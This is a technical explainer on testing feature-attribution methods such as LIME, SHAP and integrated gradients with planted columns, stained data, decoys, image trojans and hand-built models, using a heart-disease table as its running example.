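Noise columns can only expose an explainer that credits them, so one that always credits ST depression passes every noise test, even if the model never uses ST depression. To find out whether an explainer misses something important, the analyst needs a column that the model certainly uses. The surest way to get one is to plant it and make it the only informative column.

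### A planted column in the heart-disease table

The analyst first discards the diagnoses and labels each patient sick or healthy by tossing a coin, so the 13 original columns no longer predict the label. The analyst then adds a 14th column of zeros and ones that matches the new label for a random 90% of patients and has the opposite value for the rest. A column that always matched would also work, but a decision tree could then stop after a single split, which would make it unusually easy to explain.

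The next step is to retrain the model and measure its accuracy on held-out patients. A model that ignores the planted column can only guess, so it will be right about half the time, while a model that always follows the column will be right about 90% of the time. Let *q* be the share of patients for whom the model ignores the column, meaning that it would make the same prediction if the column had its other value. The accuracy *a* then satisfies

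$$a\le 0.9\,(1-q)+0.5\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{0.9-a}{0.4}$$

If the model's true accuracy is 88%, it can ignore the column for at most 5% of patients. But a small test set gives only a rough estimate of the true accuracy. If the analyst holds out a fifth of the 303 patients, or 61, the standard error is about four percentage points and the lower 95% limit on the accuracy is about 81%. At that limit, the bound on *q* rises to about 22%. With 89 held-out patients, as in the noise test, the bound would be about 19%.

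Showing that the model uses the column at all is much easier. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues devised this kind of label reassignment and calculated the probability that a model would do equally well by luck without the planted feature. For 54 correct predictions out of 61, that probability is about 2 in 10 billion.

The analyst can also switch each patient's planted value from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, and see whether the prediction changes. As with noise columns, the altered patients are as plausible as the originals. This check is better than the bound because it shows which patients' predictions depend on the column, so the analyst can score the explainer on those patients only. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a related check for text classifiers that needs no altered inputs. It takes real examples in which a cue contradicts the label,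 and tests whether the model predicts the cue's label more often for them than for examples without the cue. In the heart table, only about six of the 61 patients would have a contradictory value, too few to be much use.

A random forest may need different settings to pass the accuracy check. If each split can choose among only three of the 14 columns, a common setting for a table of this size, the planted column is unavailable at 79% of splits. At those splits, the trees use the original columns, which are now noise, and memorise the training patients whose planted value is wrong. Letting every split choose among all the columns and requiring larger groups of patients should bring the accuracy closer to 90%, but it also makes the forest less like the one the clinic uses.

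For a patient whose prediction depends on the planted column, the explainer should rank that column first and give it the right sign. A random ranking would put it first 7% of the time. The planted column's share of the total attribution is harder to judge, because the bound on *q* covers only the predicted class and the original columns can still affect the forest's probabilities. Among patients with a planted value of 1, the forest may predict a risk of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for another, and a faithful explanation has to attribute that difference to the original columns.

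Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any feature whose value equals its baseline, so if the baseline is 0, coding the planted column as −1 and +1 prevents automatic zeros.

### Marked photographs and altered reviews

Zhou and colleagues first applied label reassignment to photographs of easily confused bird species. They assigned the labels at random and altered the photographs in one class with a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noisy pixels. They trained 100 networks and examined the 70% that reached above 95% test accuracy. Because the labels were random and the alteration always agreed with them, a network this accurate can classify at most 10% of photographs without using the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore fall on the area where the alteration can appear.

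None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution on areas that covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there. A pixel inside the area got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, so SHAP did detect the alterations, but nearly a third of its attribution fell on pixels unrelated to the label.

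The results also depended on the alteration. SHAP assigned more importance to larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend as the alteration became more visible. This is a drawback because people most need explainers to find marks they would otherwise overlook. The methods tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either as evidence. LIME, for example, hides parts of an image, so it can remove a watermark but can't easily create one.

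For text, Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews and again assigned labels at random. They replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Its attention mechanism gave each word a weight when combining the words into a summary, and people often read such weights as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. In a variant where only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs.

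The network may be using the article despite the low weights. It processes the whole sentence before it applies attention, so its representation of "beer" can already contain information about the "the" before it. If the network uses the article by attending to "beer", then an attention weight is a poor measure of how much a word matters.

Rationale models, which select a few words and make the prediction from those words alone, did better on the same task. When Zhou and colleagues let them select about 7% to 15% of the words, nearly all picked out the articles almost perfectly. The exception was one model that tended to take the first few words of the review. In the variant with irrelevant articles, some models selected articles unrelated to the label and missed some that were related. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but it doesn't stop the model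 from including useless ones.

### Data staining

Label reassignment replaces all the labels, but researchers can also change only some of them. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) picked two words at random, found all the reviews that contained both, and gave those reviews whichever label was rarer among them. A model trained on the altered data should learn that the two words together are a reason for that label. Before testing any explainer, they required the model to give that label to at least 90% of the reviews containing both words. The average was 95%.

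They then took test reviews whose labels the rule had changed, and counted how many of the two words appeared among each explainer's top one to five features. They compared LIME, SHAP and a "greedy" method that deletes the words whose removal changes the output most. The reviews covered films, phones and books. For each dataset and type of model, they tried five random rules and explained 50 reviews per rule.

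The greedy method was usually the best or among the best on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. LIME and SHAP did better on single decision trees. SHAP did badly on boosted trees, although this may be partly because Sippy and colleagues used its general-purpose version instead of the one designed for trees.

They were surprised that the greedy method succeeded, because it ignores interactions between words. The rule's form may have helped. The rule applies only when both words are present, so a method that deletes each word separately should identify both. If either word had been enough to trigger the rule, deleting one would have changed nothing, and the same method might have missed both.

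More seriously, staining relies on words already in the data, which may have substitutes. If two words always occur together, a model can learn the rule from either, and an explainer that correctly names the word the model uses may get no credit. Sippy and colleagues suggest repeating the test with many random rules. They put the chance that a single run unfairly favours one particular explainer over another at 1 in 4, so the chance that five runs all do so is 1 in 1,024.

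Repetition makes the comparison fairer, but it can't always distinguish a faithful explainer from one that guesses. Suppose the model chooses at random between two identical words. An explainer that correctly names the word the model uses will match the rule half the time, but so will one that ignores the model and picks one of the words at random, however many times the test is repeated. A planted column with random labels avoids this problem because no other column can replace it.

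### Decoy columns

The published test most like the one for the heart table is in *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). They took 100 records of breast tumours, 50 from each class, and added the measurements of one iris flower to each record, using a different iris species for each class. The table had 30 tumour columns and four flower columns. Their neural network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits. Accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network had relied on them.

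Plain gradients gave the flower columns large scores. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when the researchers changed how it altered the data. They suggest the table may be a "pathological case" for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful pieces of the input. The heart table also contains continuous measurements, so the same could happen there.

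LIME's explanation was partly right, but it wrongly left out the flowers. Ross and colleagues kept the real labels, and the network was still correct 81% of the time without the flowers, so it must have used the tumour measurements too.

The evidence for gradients is stronger than usual because the researchers also used them to change the network. They retrained it with a penalty on large gradients in the flower columns, and the retrained networks were almost exactly as accurate without the flowers as with them. If the gradients had misrepresented how the network used the flowers, penalizing large gradients would probably not have removed its dependence on them.

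Ross and colleagues also tested decoys in images. They put a grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit, with a shade that depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without the squares. Both LIME and gradients revealed the network's reliance on the squares, although LIME had missed a decoy in a table.

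### LIME's simulated user

Ribeiro and colleagues used planted features to test whether LIME helps someone choose the better of two models, using a program to simulate the person. They added ten artificial features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped a model predict the class.

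These artificial features are much weaker clues than most planted features. With classes of equal size, a model using only one of them would be right 55% of the time. If all ten were independent and favoured the same class, a model that combined them perfectly would be right about 68% of the time.

The researchers repeatedly trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 trees, until the two forests' validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but their test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Nobody could therefore tell from validation accuracy which forest was better. A clinic would have the same problem if its validation patients came from the same flawed source as its training patients.

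The simulated user received explanations of some of each forest's validation predictions and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the predictions it distrusted in the whole validation set. With LIME, it distrusted a prediction if removing the marked features from LIME's linear model changed the predicted class. With a greedy method that removes words until the prediction changes, it distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature. The simulated user chose the forest with fewer distrusted predictions, and the choice was correct if that forest had the higher test accuracy.

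Across 800 runs, LIME consistently led to better choices than the greedy method. An older method, which takes gradients of a smooth approximation to the model, led to choices only slightly better than guessing. LIME worked best when the researchers chose explanations that covered as many important features as possible, instead of choosing them at random. This made the most difference when the simulated user saw only a few explanations.

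However, the simulated user knows which features are artificial, and a real user would not. The test therefore measures whether the explanations include the artificial features, but a person might see them there and not realise that anything was wrong. In the study with dog photographs, even people who had received a warning rarely rejected the flawed model.

The comparison with the greedy method is also uneven. The simulated user distrusted a prediction if its greedy explanation contained even one marked feature, but with LIME the user took the size of the feature's effect into account. Some of LIME's advantage may come from this more forgiving rule.

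Test accuracy is also an indirect sign of which forest relied more on the artificial features. The test set had 400 reviews, so a 5% difference is 20 reviews, and some of the selected pairs may have differed partly by chance. The same paper has a more direct test without this weakness, in which LIME recovered over 90% of the features used by deliberately sparse models.

### Triggers in image classifiers

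Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers, or "trojans", in networks that classify photographs. For one kind of trigger, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, into about one in 3,000 training images and gave those images a wrong label. The network then gave the same wrong label to between 92% and 98% of new images containing the small picture, depending on which picture was used.

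The correct map has a 1 for every pixel under the trigger and a 0 everywhere else. The researchers used 100 images and two networks to measure how well this map correlated with the maps from 16 attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the prediction, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods were modestly better on average.

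The triggers were compact square patches, which probably suited occlusion. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and combinations of them. The map treated as correct is also questionable for some triggers. Two of the four triggers worked only on images of one class, such as a green star on a picture of a wallet. A faithful map should give some credit to the wallet, but the scoring would count that as an error.

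Casper has also scored the maps by their average distance from the correct map, and compared them with a blank map that is zero everywhere. All but one of the 16 methods scored worse than the blank map almost every time. He cautions that a map can score worse and still be informative, because a person may recognise the trigger even if the map doesn't match its exact outline or highlights other areas too. But he also notes that the blank map is easy to outscore, since a map could do so by highlighting only a single pixel under the trigger.

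Some arithmetic supports the caution. The trigger was 64 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so it covered about 8% of the area, which gives the blank map an average error of 0.08. A map that gave the trigger 1 and every other pixel 0.1 would have a higher average error, 0.09, even though it showed the trigger clearly and had a correlation of 1 with the correct map. The comparison with the edge detector is therefore better evidence against the methods, though it is less damning.

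### Are planted features too easy?

A column that agrees with the label 90% of the time is probably a better predictor than anything in the real heart table, and the rule for using it is very simple. Casper and colleagues similarly note that networks tend to learn the trojans in their test very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault.

This makes a pass less impressive and a failure more worrying. If LIME can miss flower measurements that raise accuracy by 11 percentage points, there is little reason to expect it to find a column that raises accuracy by two.

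The analyst can make the test harder by weakening the planted column, but accuracy then becomes a poor check on whether the model uses the column. Suppose the column agrees with the label 70% of the time and the model is 68% accurate. The bound on *q* is 10% if that accuracy is exact, but about 59% after allowing for sampling error in a test set of only 61 patients. Switching the column's value for each patient still works as a check, however weak the column is.

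Some real faults resemble planted columns. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Ross and colleagues describe a subtler fault in a model of pneumonia patients, where asthma appeared to lower the risk because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma is a legitimate medical feature, but the direction of its effect suggests a fault. This is a good reason to check the sign of the planted column's score as well as its rank.

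### When the model has an alternative

A model may not use a planted feature even if the feature predicts the label perfectly. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in a test that Adebayo and others published in 2020. The training images paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and the testers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal could also have been correct.

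The heart table would have the same problem if the analyst kept the real diagnoses, because a model could predict them fairly well from the 13 original columns without using the planted feature. Random labels remove that option, but the model then no longer predicts heart disease, so the test may reveal little about explanations of a model that does.

A compromise is to keep each patient's diagnosis with probability *r* and reverse it otherwise. For *r* between 0.5 and 0.9, a model that ignores the planted column can be right at most a share *r* of the time, so the bound becomes

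$$q\le\frac{0.9-a}{0.9-r}$$

With *r* at 0.7 and an accuracy of 88%, the model may ignore the planted column for up to 10% of patients, instead of 5%. The right division of credit is also less clear, because both the planted column and the original ones now help the model predict the label. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to show that if the planted feature always agrees with the label and the model is nearly perfect, the feature should get at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, or 80% when *r* is 0.7. In their bird photographs, the credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as *r* rose, as expected, but the credit it gave to the other alterations did not.

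In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied some of the texts in real datasets, inserted special words that determined the label into the copies, and added them to the originals, which made the datasets 20% larger. Networks trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7% on test sets made up entirely of altered texts, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%. The networks trained on the mixture must therefore have used the special words. They were still almost as accurate as the others on ordinary texts.

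The same approach could work for the heart table. The analyst would copy about 42 of the 208 training patients, give the copies random labels, and add a column that encodes the label for the copies and is zero for everyone else. The model could then learn both to predict heart disease and to use the planted column, though 42 copies may be too few for a forest to learn to use the column reliably.

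### One pattern or several

An explainer that finds one planted pattern may miss another. SHAP's attribution followed watermarks much better than the other alterations to the bird photographs, and the greedy method's success with data staining didn't extend to single decision trees. Results also depend on the explainer's settings. Bastings and colleagues planted single words, pairs of words that counted only when both were present, and pairs whose order determined the label. They found that some of the most popular settings did badly even on simple patterns, and that choices such as the baseline for integrated gradients could make a significant difference.

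The best response is to plant the kind of pattern the analyst is worried about, using the same explainer settings as in the real analysis. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before explaining the actual model. If a clinic suspects that its model treats older patients differently, the analyst could plant a column that predicts the label only for patients over 60. The explainer should then give that column substantial credit for those patients and little for the rest.

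A harder version uses two planted columns of random zeros and ones, with patients labelled sick if the two values match and healthy if they differ. Neither column predicts the label on its own, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a forest's predictions, and the forest may never learn the rule. If that happens, its accuracy on held-out patients will stay near 50%, and the analyst will know that the explainer isn't wrong to leave out the columns.

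## Using models whose relevant features are known in advance

A test with a planted column can fail before the explainer runs, because the forest may never learn to use the column. The analyst can avoid this by explaining a model whose workings are already known, such as the clinic's formula. The explanation is then checked against the model itself, so the diagnoses no longer matter.

How sure the analyst can be of which features a model uses depends on the kind of model. A network trained on data from a known formula gives the weakest guarantee, because it may learn something other than the formula. A small linear model or decision tree is better, because anyone can read which features it uses. A network whose weights a programmer has set by hand gives the strongest guarantee.

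### Networks trained on a known formula

Suppose an analyst calculates a risk score for each patient from ST depression and age, then trains a network to predict the score. If the two features are independent, the network needs both to predict new patients' scores perfectly. If they are correlated, it can predict the scores quite well by relying mostly on one.

High accuracy on the training data is even weaker evidence that a network uses the intended features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels were supposed to depend on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An explanation method that gave the centre no credit would have been right about this network, but an answer key based on the design of the images would have marked it wrong.

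*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by calculating the key from the trained network. Its library, XAI-Bench, draws the features from a multivariate normal distribution, with the same correlation ρ between every pair in most experiments. It then applies a function to each feature and adds the results to get the label. In the linear version, the weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first feature has no effect on the label. Other versions use step functions, curves such as cosines, or two sets of weights for different parts of the data.

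Because Liu and colleagues know the distribution of the features, they can calculate the network's average output when only some of the features are known. This gives them exact conditional Shapley values, which they could only approximate on real tabular data. They measured how well each explainer's scores correlated with these values. They also used a simpler reference value, the change in the output when one feature is unknown and the others are known. The table gives averages over ten runs for a network trained on a sum of curves, with ρ = 0.5.

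| Explainer | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Correlation with single-feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.11 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on each other. MAPLE fits a linear model to similar training cases, L2X learns to pick the most informative features, and breakDown picks features one after another by their effect on the output.

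SHAPR had an advantage over SHAP because it estimates the conditional version, which the key also uses. breakDown had a similar advantage on monotonicity, another of the benchmark's scores, which measures whether each feature added in order of importance changes the output less than the one before. Liu and colleagues explain that the way breakDown chooses features is much like the way monotonicity is measured. breakDown came last on the exact Shapley values but first on monotonicity, with 0.562, only slightly above the 0.525 for random numbers.

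Most explainers did worse as the correlation between features rose. On the linear data, most scored above 0.9 on the single-feature key when the features were independent, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation (ρ) reached 0.99. A likely reason is that LIME alters each feature separately, which creates combinations of values absent from the network's training data.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a smaller problem in their framework of September 2026. They trained a network to predict whether

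$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

Each feature can take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which makes about 1.03 million possible inputs. The researchers generated about 4 million samples, so the network was probably trained on nearly every possible input. Altering an input therefore never produces one unlike the training data. The researchers define a feature's correct importance as the fall in the network's output when the feature moves down by one step.

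Each explainer was graded by the overlap between its scores and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 0.98, and LORE, which learns rules around a single case, scored 0.78. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both scored 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. Taken at face value, these results would be a strong reason to stop using SHAP and LIME on tabular data.

### Models that use only a few features

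If a model is simple enough, researchers can read it to see which features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any one review. They then used each explainer to pick up to ten words per prediction and measured its recall, which is the share of the words used by the model that the explanation included.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model, on both book and DVD reviews. The greedy method did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because changing one word often has no effect on a tree's output.

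Recall doesn't check the size or sign of a score, and it doesn't penalise extra features. If a prediction depended on three words, an explanation could list those three and seven irrelevant ones and still have 100% recall. This matters little for text, where a random list of ten words would almost never contain the right ones. But in the heart table, a random list of 10 of the 13 features would have an average recall of 77%.

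Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, adapt the test to tabular data and add precision, the share of the features listed in an explanation that the model used. Their models are decision trees, and the correct features for a patient are those on the patient's path through the tree. In their example, a tree predicts diabetes for someone with a glucose level below 127.5 and more than five pregnancies, so glucose and pregnancies are the correct features. They average ten explanations per patient to reduce the effect of LIME's randomness. For precision, they count only features whose scores are in the top quarter of the score range.

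The set of features on the decision path isn't always the right answer key for SHAP. Suppose a tree first checks whether ST depression is above 2 mm. If so, it checks the vessel count next; otherwise, it checks the maximum heart rate. For a patient with 1 mm of ST depression, the path contains only ST depression and maximum heart rate. But SHAP also uses the tree's predictions with ST depression treated as unknown, and some of those depend on the vessel count. SHAP can therefore correctly give the vessel count some credit, but the test would count this as an error.

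### Coefficients or contributions

Even a linear model has two possible answer keys. One is the model's coefficients, and the other is each feature's contribution to the prediction, which is the coefficient times the patient's distance from the average. The constructed patient from the noise tests shows how the two differ.

| Column | Coefficient | Patient's value | Contribution | Rank by coefficient | Rank by contribution |
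|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST depression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum heart rate | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3 | 2 |

The gradient of a linear model is its coefficients, so an explainer that returns gradients passes, by definition, a test that compares explanations with the coefficients. On the same test, an explainer that returns the exact contributions has a rank correlation of only 0.5 and gives age the opposite sign. If the test uses the contributions as the correct answers instead, the gradient explainer scores 0.5.

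A public benchmark shows how large the effect can be on real tables. Its key is the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability. One of its tables comes from the Framingham heart study and another records diabetes in Pima women. These are the average rank correlations between the explainers' scores and the coefficients:

| Explainer | Heart study | Diabetes |
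|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | −0.05 |

SHAP looks little better than random on the diabetes table, even though the model is a very simple one, logistic regression. SHAP does badly because it reports contributions. Gradient times input also reports contributions, since it multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients normally includes a similar multiplication, by the distance from the baseline, but the benchmark's settings switched it off. With the standard formula, integrated gradients would not have scored perfectly.

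In the heart study, plain gradients ranked the features perfectly but almost never had the same sign as the coefficients. Most likely, the software explained the predicted class, which for most people in the study is the absence of disease, so every sign was reversed. Analysts should check which class an explanation refers to before concluding that its signs are wrong.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, reject coefficients as a key for LIME and SHAP and use contributions instead. Their models add up separate terms, each of which depends on one feature or a small group:

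$$F(x)=\sum_{j} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Here *D<sub>j</sub>* is the set of features in term *j*, and the term's value is its correct contribution. Some of the models are generalised additive models with a smooth curve for each term, and others use a small neural network for each term. The table gives the cosine distance between the correct contributions and each explainer's. This distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.

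| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO (home loans) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO (home loans) | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |

SHAP is now almost perfect and LIME is often poor, the reverse of the result with coefficients. SHAP does well here for the same reason that gradients did well with coefficients. If every term depends on a single feature, the independent version of SHAP gives each feature the value of its term minus the term's average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so only estimation errors remain.

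This correction adds part of the right answer to SHAP's output. With the same correction, an explainer that always returned zero would report the average contributions, which could be close to right if the terms vary little between patients. LIME's conversion, by contrast, causes some of its error. The researchers multiply LIME's slope by the feature's value, which works for straight lines but not for curves. If a term is the square of ST depression, its contribution at 3 mm is 9, but the slope there is 6, so even a perfect local line would give 6 × 3 = 18.

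SHAPR gives credit to unused features that correlate with used ones. The additive test counts this credit as an error, so one should expect SHAPR to do worse than SHAP on correlated data, though Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that it did. SHAPR came first in XAI-Bench, which counted the same credit as correct.

The framework of September 2026 amounts to another coefficient test. In a linear model, lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 times its coefficient, whatever the patient's values are. If the coefficients are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the correct shares under this test are 57%, 29% and 14%. For a patient with values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, SHAP with a baseline of zero would correctly report contributions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, or 25%, 50% and 25%. The overlap between the two sets of shares is 0.68, which is close to what SHAP scored on the real network. A method that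 reports contributions faithfully can therefore score about as badly in this test as SHAP did.

LIME came last in that framework, although it had almost matched the coefficients in the heart study. Different settings probably explain this. In the heart study, LIME made small random changes around each person's values, so it estimated slopes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had it replace features with zero, which measures something closer to a contribution. They also tested silhouettes of birds, where the answer key was the effect of removing a whole part, such as a wing. Gradients scored only 0.38 on that test, and LIME scored 0.29.

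The answer key should match what the explainer claims to report, which is slopes for LIME with small input changes and contributions for SHAP. Such a test reveals mistakes in the software or its settings. It can't show which explainer is better, because slopes and contributions measure different things.

### Joint effects

Explanations are harder to score when a model's features act together. If a term depends on both ST depression and heart rate, Carmichael and Scheirer add the explainer's scores for the two features and compare the total with the term. They used this method on 2,000 random formulas as well as on the real tables. All the explainers they tested became less accurate as the models gained more features, more joint effects and more features per joint effect, though SHAP remained the most accurate.

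As with grouped features, the total doesn't show how the explainer divides the credit. The averages for LIME also overstate how well it performs, because it failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas, and those it did explain were simpler.

In the experiments on real data, an explainer whose scores added up to an accurate prediction didn't necessarily get the individual contributions right. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the models, though each correlation is based on only four or five explainers.

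### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues programmed a network by hand, so they knew what every weight was for. The network takes an image of coloured patches on a plain background and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. The first layers detect particular colours, the next ones count the pixels of each colour, and the last ones pass on the counts. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it about half the size of a small standard image network.

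Every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of a given colour raise that colour's score, and pixels in patches of other colours lower it. The researchers also made the network respond unpredictably to colours outside its list, because trained networks often behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs. An explainer passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. This score is high only if most of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and most relevant pixels receive some attribution.

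The results depended heavily on settings. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed with pure black. Occlusion also needed the right baseline. LIME, which first divides an image into regions, passed when the Segment Anything model made the regions but failed with another method. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately.

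Some of these failures may not occur in ordinary networks. Each colour detector responds to one exact shade and switches off if any channel differs by even one of its 256 levels. Few trained networks react so abruptly, and gradients are particularly sensitive to such jumps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they present the test as a way to find unfaithful methods, not to rank good ones.

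For the heart table, setting a model by hand takes only a few lines of code. Suppose an analyst writes a rule that gives a risk of 0.8 if ST depression is above 2 mm and maximum heart rate is below 120, and 0.3 otherwise. Imagine that 20% of patients meet the first condition and 25% meet the second, independently of each other. For a patient who meets both, SHAP needs four values:

$$v(\varnothing)=0.325,\quad v(\{\text{ST}\})=0.425,\quad v(\{\text{HR}\})=0.4,\quad v(\{\text{ST},\text{HR}\})=0.8$$

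Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for ST depression and 0.225 for heart rate. The other 11 features should get exactly zero. Any SHAP program that returns different values has a fault or is using too few samples. Coefficient tests fail on this rule because its output changes only at the thresholds. For a patient with an ST depression of 3 mm and a heart rate of 110, an answer key based on tiny changes to the inputs would assign zero importance to every feature.

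### Do the results apply to forests and boosted trees?

A clinic cares about explanations of its own model, which may be a random forest or a set of boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). The best argument for the relevance of tests on simple models is that LIME and the general version of SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they run the same code on a two-line rule as on a forest. A wrong baseline or a reversed class will distort the explanations in both cases, but is much easier to notice with the rule.

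Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes, which usually contain more joint effects. Their own results make this less certain, because LIME's errors were much larger for the smooth curves than for the networks on all three tables, even though people find the curves easier to understand.

Zhang and colleagues make the more modest argument that one failure refutes the claim that a method works for every model of a certain kind, while a pass doesn't prove it. This is logically sound, but a clinic only needs a method that works for its own forest, and a failure on exact-colour detectors is little evidence of whether it does.

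The best argument against trusting good scores on simple models comes from Velmurugan and colleagues, who warn that an explainer can be faithful to a simple model without being faithful to a complex one. LIME fits a straight line, so a linear model is its easiest test. A forest's predictions change in hundreds of small jumps, and the slope LIME finds depends on how many of those jumps its altered patient records cross. The version of SHAP for trees reads the tree structure directly, so a test on a formula wouldn't run the relevant code.

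The evidence favours this argument. In XAI-Bench, MAPLE was much less accurate on decision trees than on linear regressions or neural networks, while the accuracy of SHAP and LIME changed little. Velmurugan and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness depended on the model, the explainer and the complexity of the data, and they found no method that was better overall. A method that fails because of bad settings will probably also fail on the clinic's model, but one that scores well may not do well there.

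An analyst can narrow the gap by making the known model as similar as possible to the real one. For boosted trees, this means writing several small trees by hand, with the same depth as the real ones, and loading them into the same software. The exact Shapley values are still easy to calculate if the trees use only four or five features.

Velmurugan and colleagues suggest another way to connect tests on readable models to black boxes. They first score explanations of a readable tree against its paths, then use the same tree to tune a removal test, and finally apply that test to the black box. This covers the clinic's real model only if a removal test that works on one small tree also works on a forest.

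### Simulating a heart-disease table

The easiest way to preserve the real correlations is to use the real patient data. An analyst can write a rule by hand and explain its predictions for all 297 complete rows without training a model or changing any feature. But a network or forest needs more than 297 rows to learn a formula, and exact conditional Shapley values require a known distribution.

Liu and colleagues show how to generate more rows from a table of wines with 11 continuous features and a table of forest fires with 12. They standardise the features, calculate the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together, and draw new rows from a bell curve with the same matrix. For the wines, they label each new row with a model that looks up the most similar real rows. The simulated features differed from the real ones by an average of 0.20 for the wines and 0.17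 for the fires, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different).

Many columns in the heart table are codes, so drawing values from a bell curve would produce invalid entries, such as 0.37 for sex. One remedy is to match simulated values to real ones by rank. The patient with the lowest simulated cholesterol gets the lowest real value, and the lowest simulated values for sex become 0 in the same proportion as in the real table.

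Turning a continuous column into zeros and ones weakens its correlations. If two bell-curve columns have a correlation of ρ and the analyst splits both in the middle, the new correlation is

$$r=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.33, and the analyst has to start with 0.71 to end up with 0.5. For uneven splits, the simplest method is to adjust the starting value by trial and error.

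Chest pain type is harder to handle because its four codes have no order. The analyst can leave it out of the bell curve and copy it from the most similar real patient, as Liu and colleagues do with the labels. The same method works for the resting electrocardiogram and the heart scan.

Generating the labels from a formula is better than copying them. Copied labels look realistic, but nobody knows which features determine them, so the list of relevant features has to come entirely from the trained model. With a formula that uses ST depression, heart rate, vessel count and one joint effect, the list could come from either the formula or the trained model.

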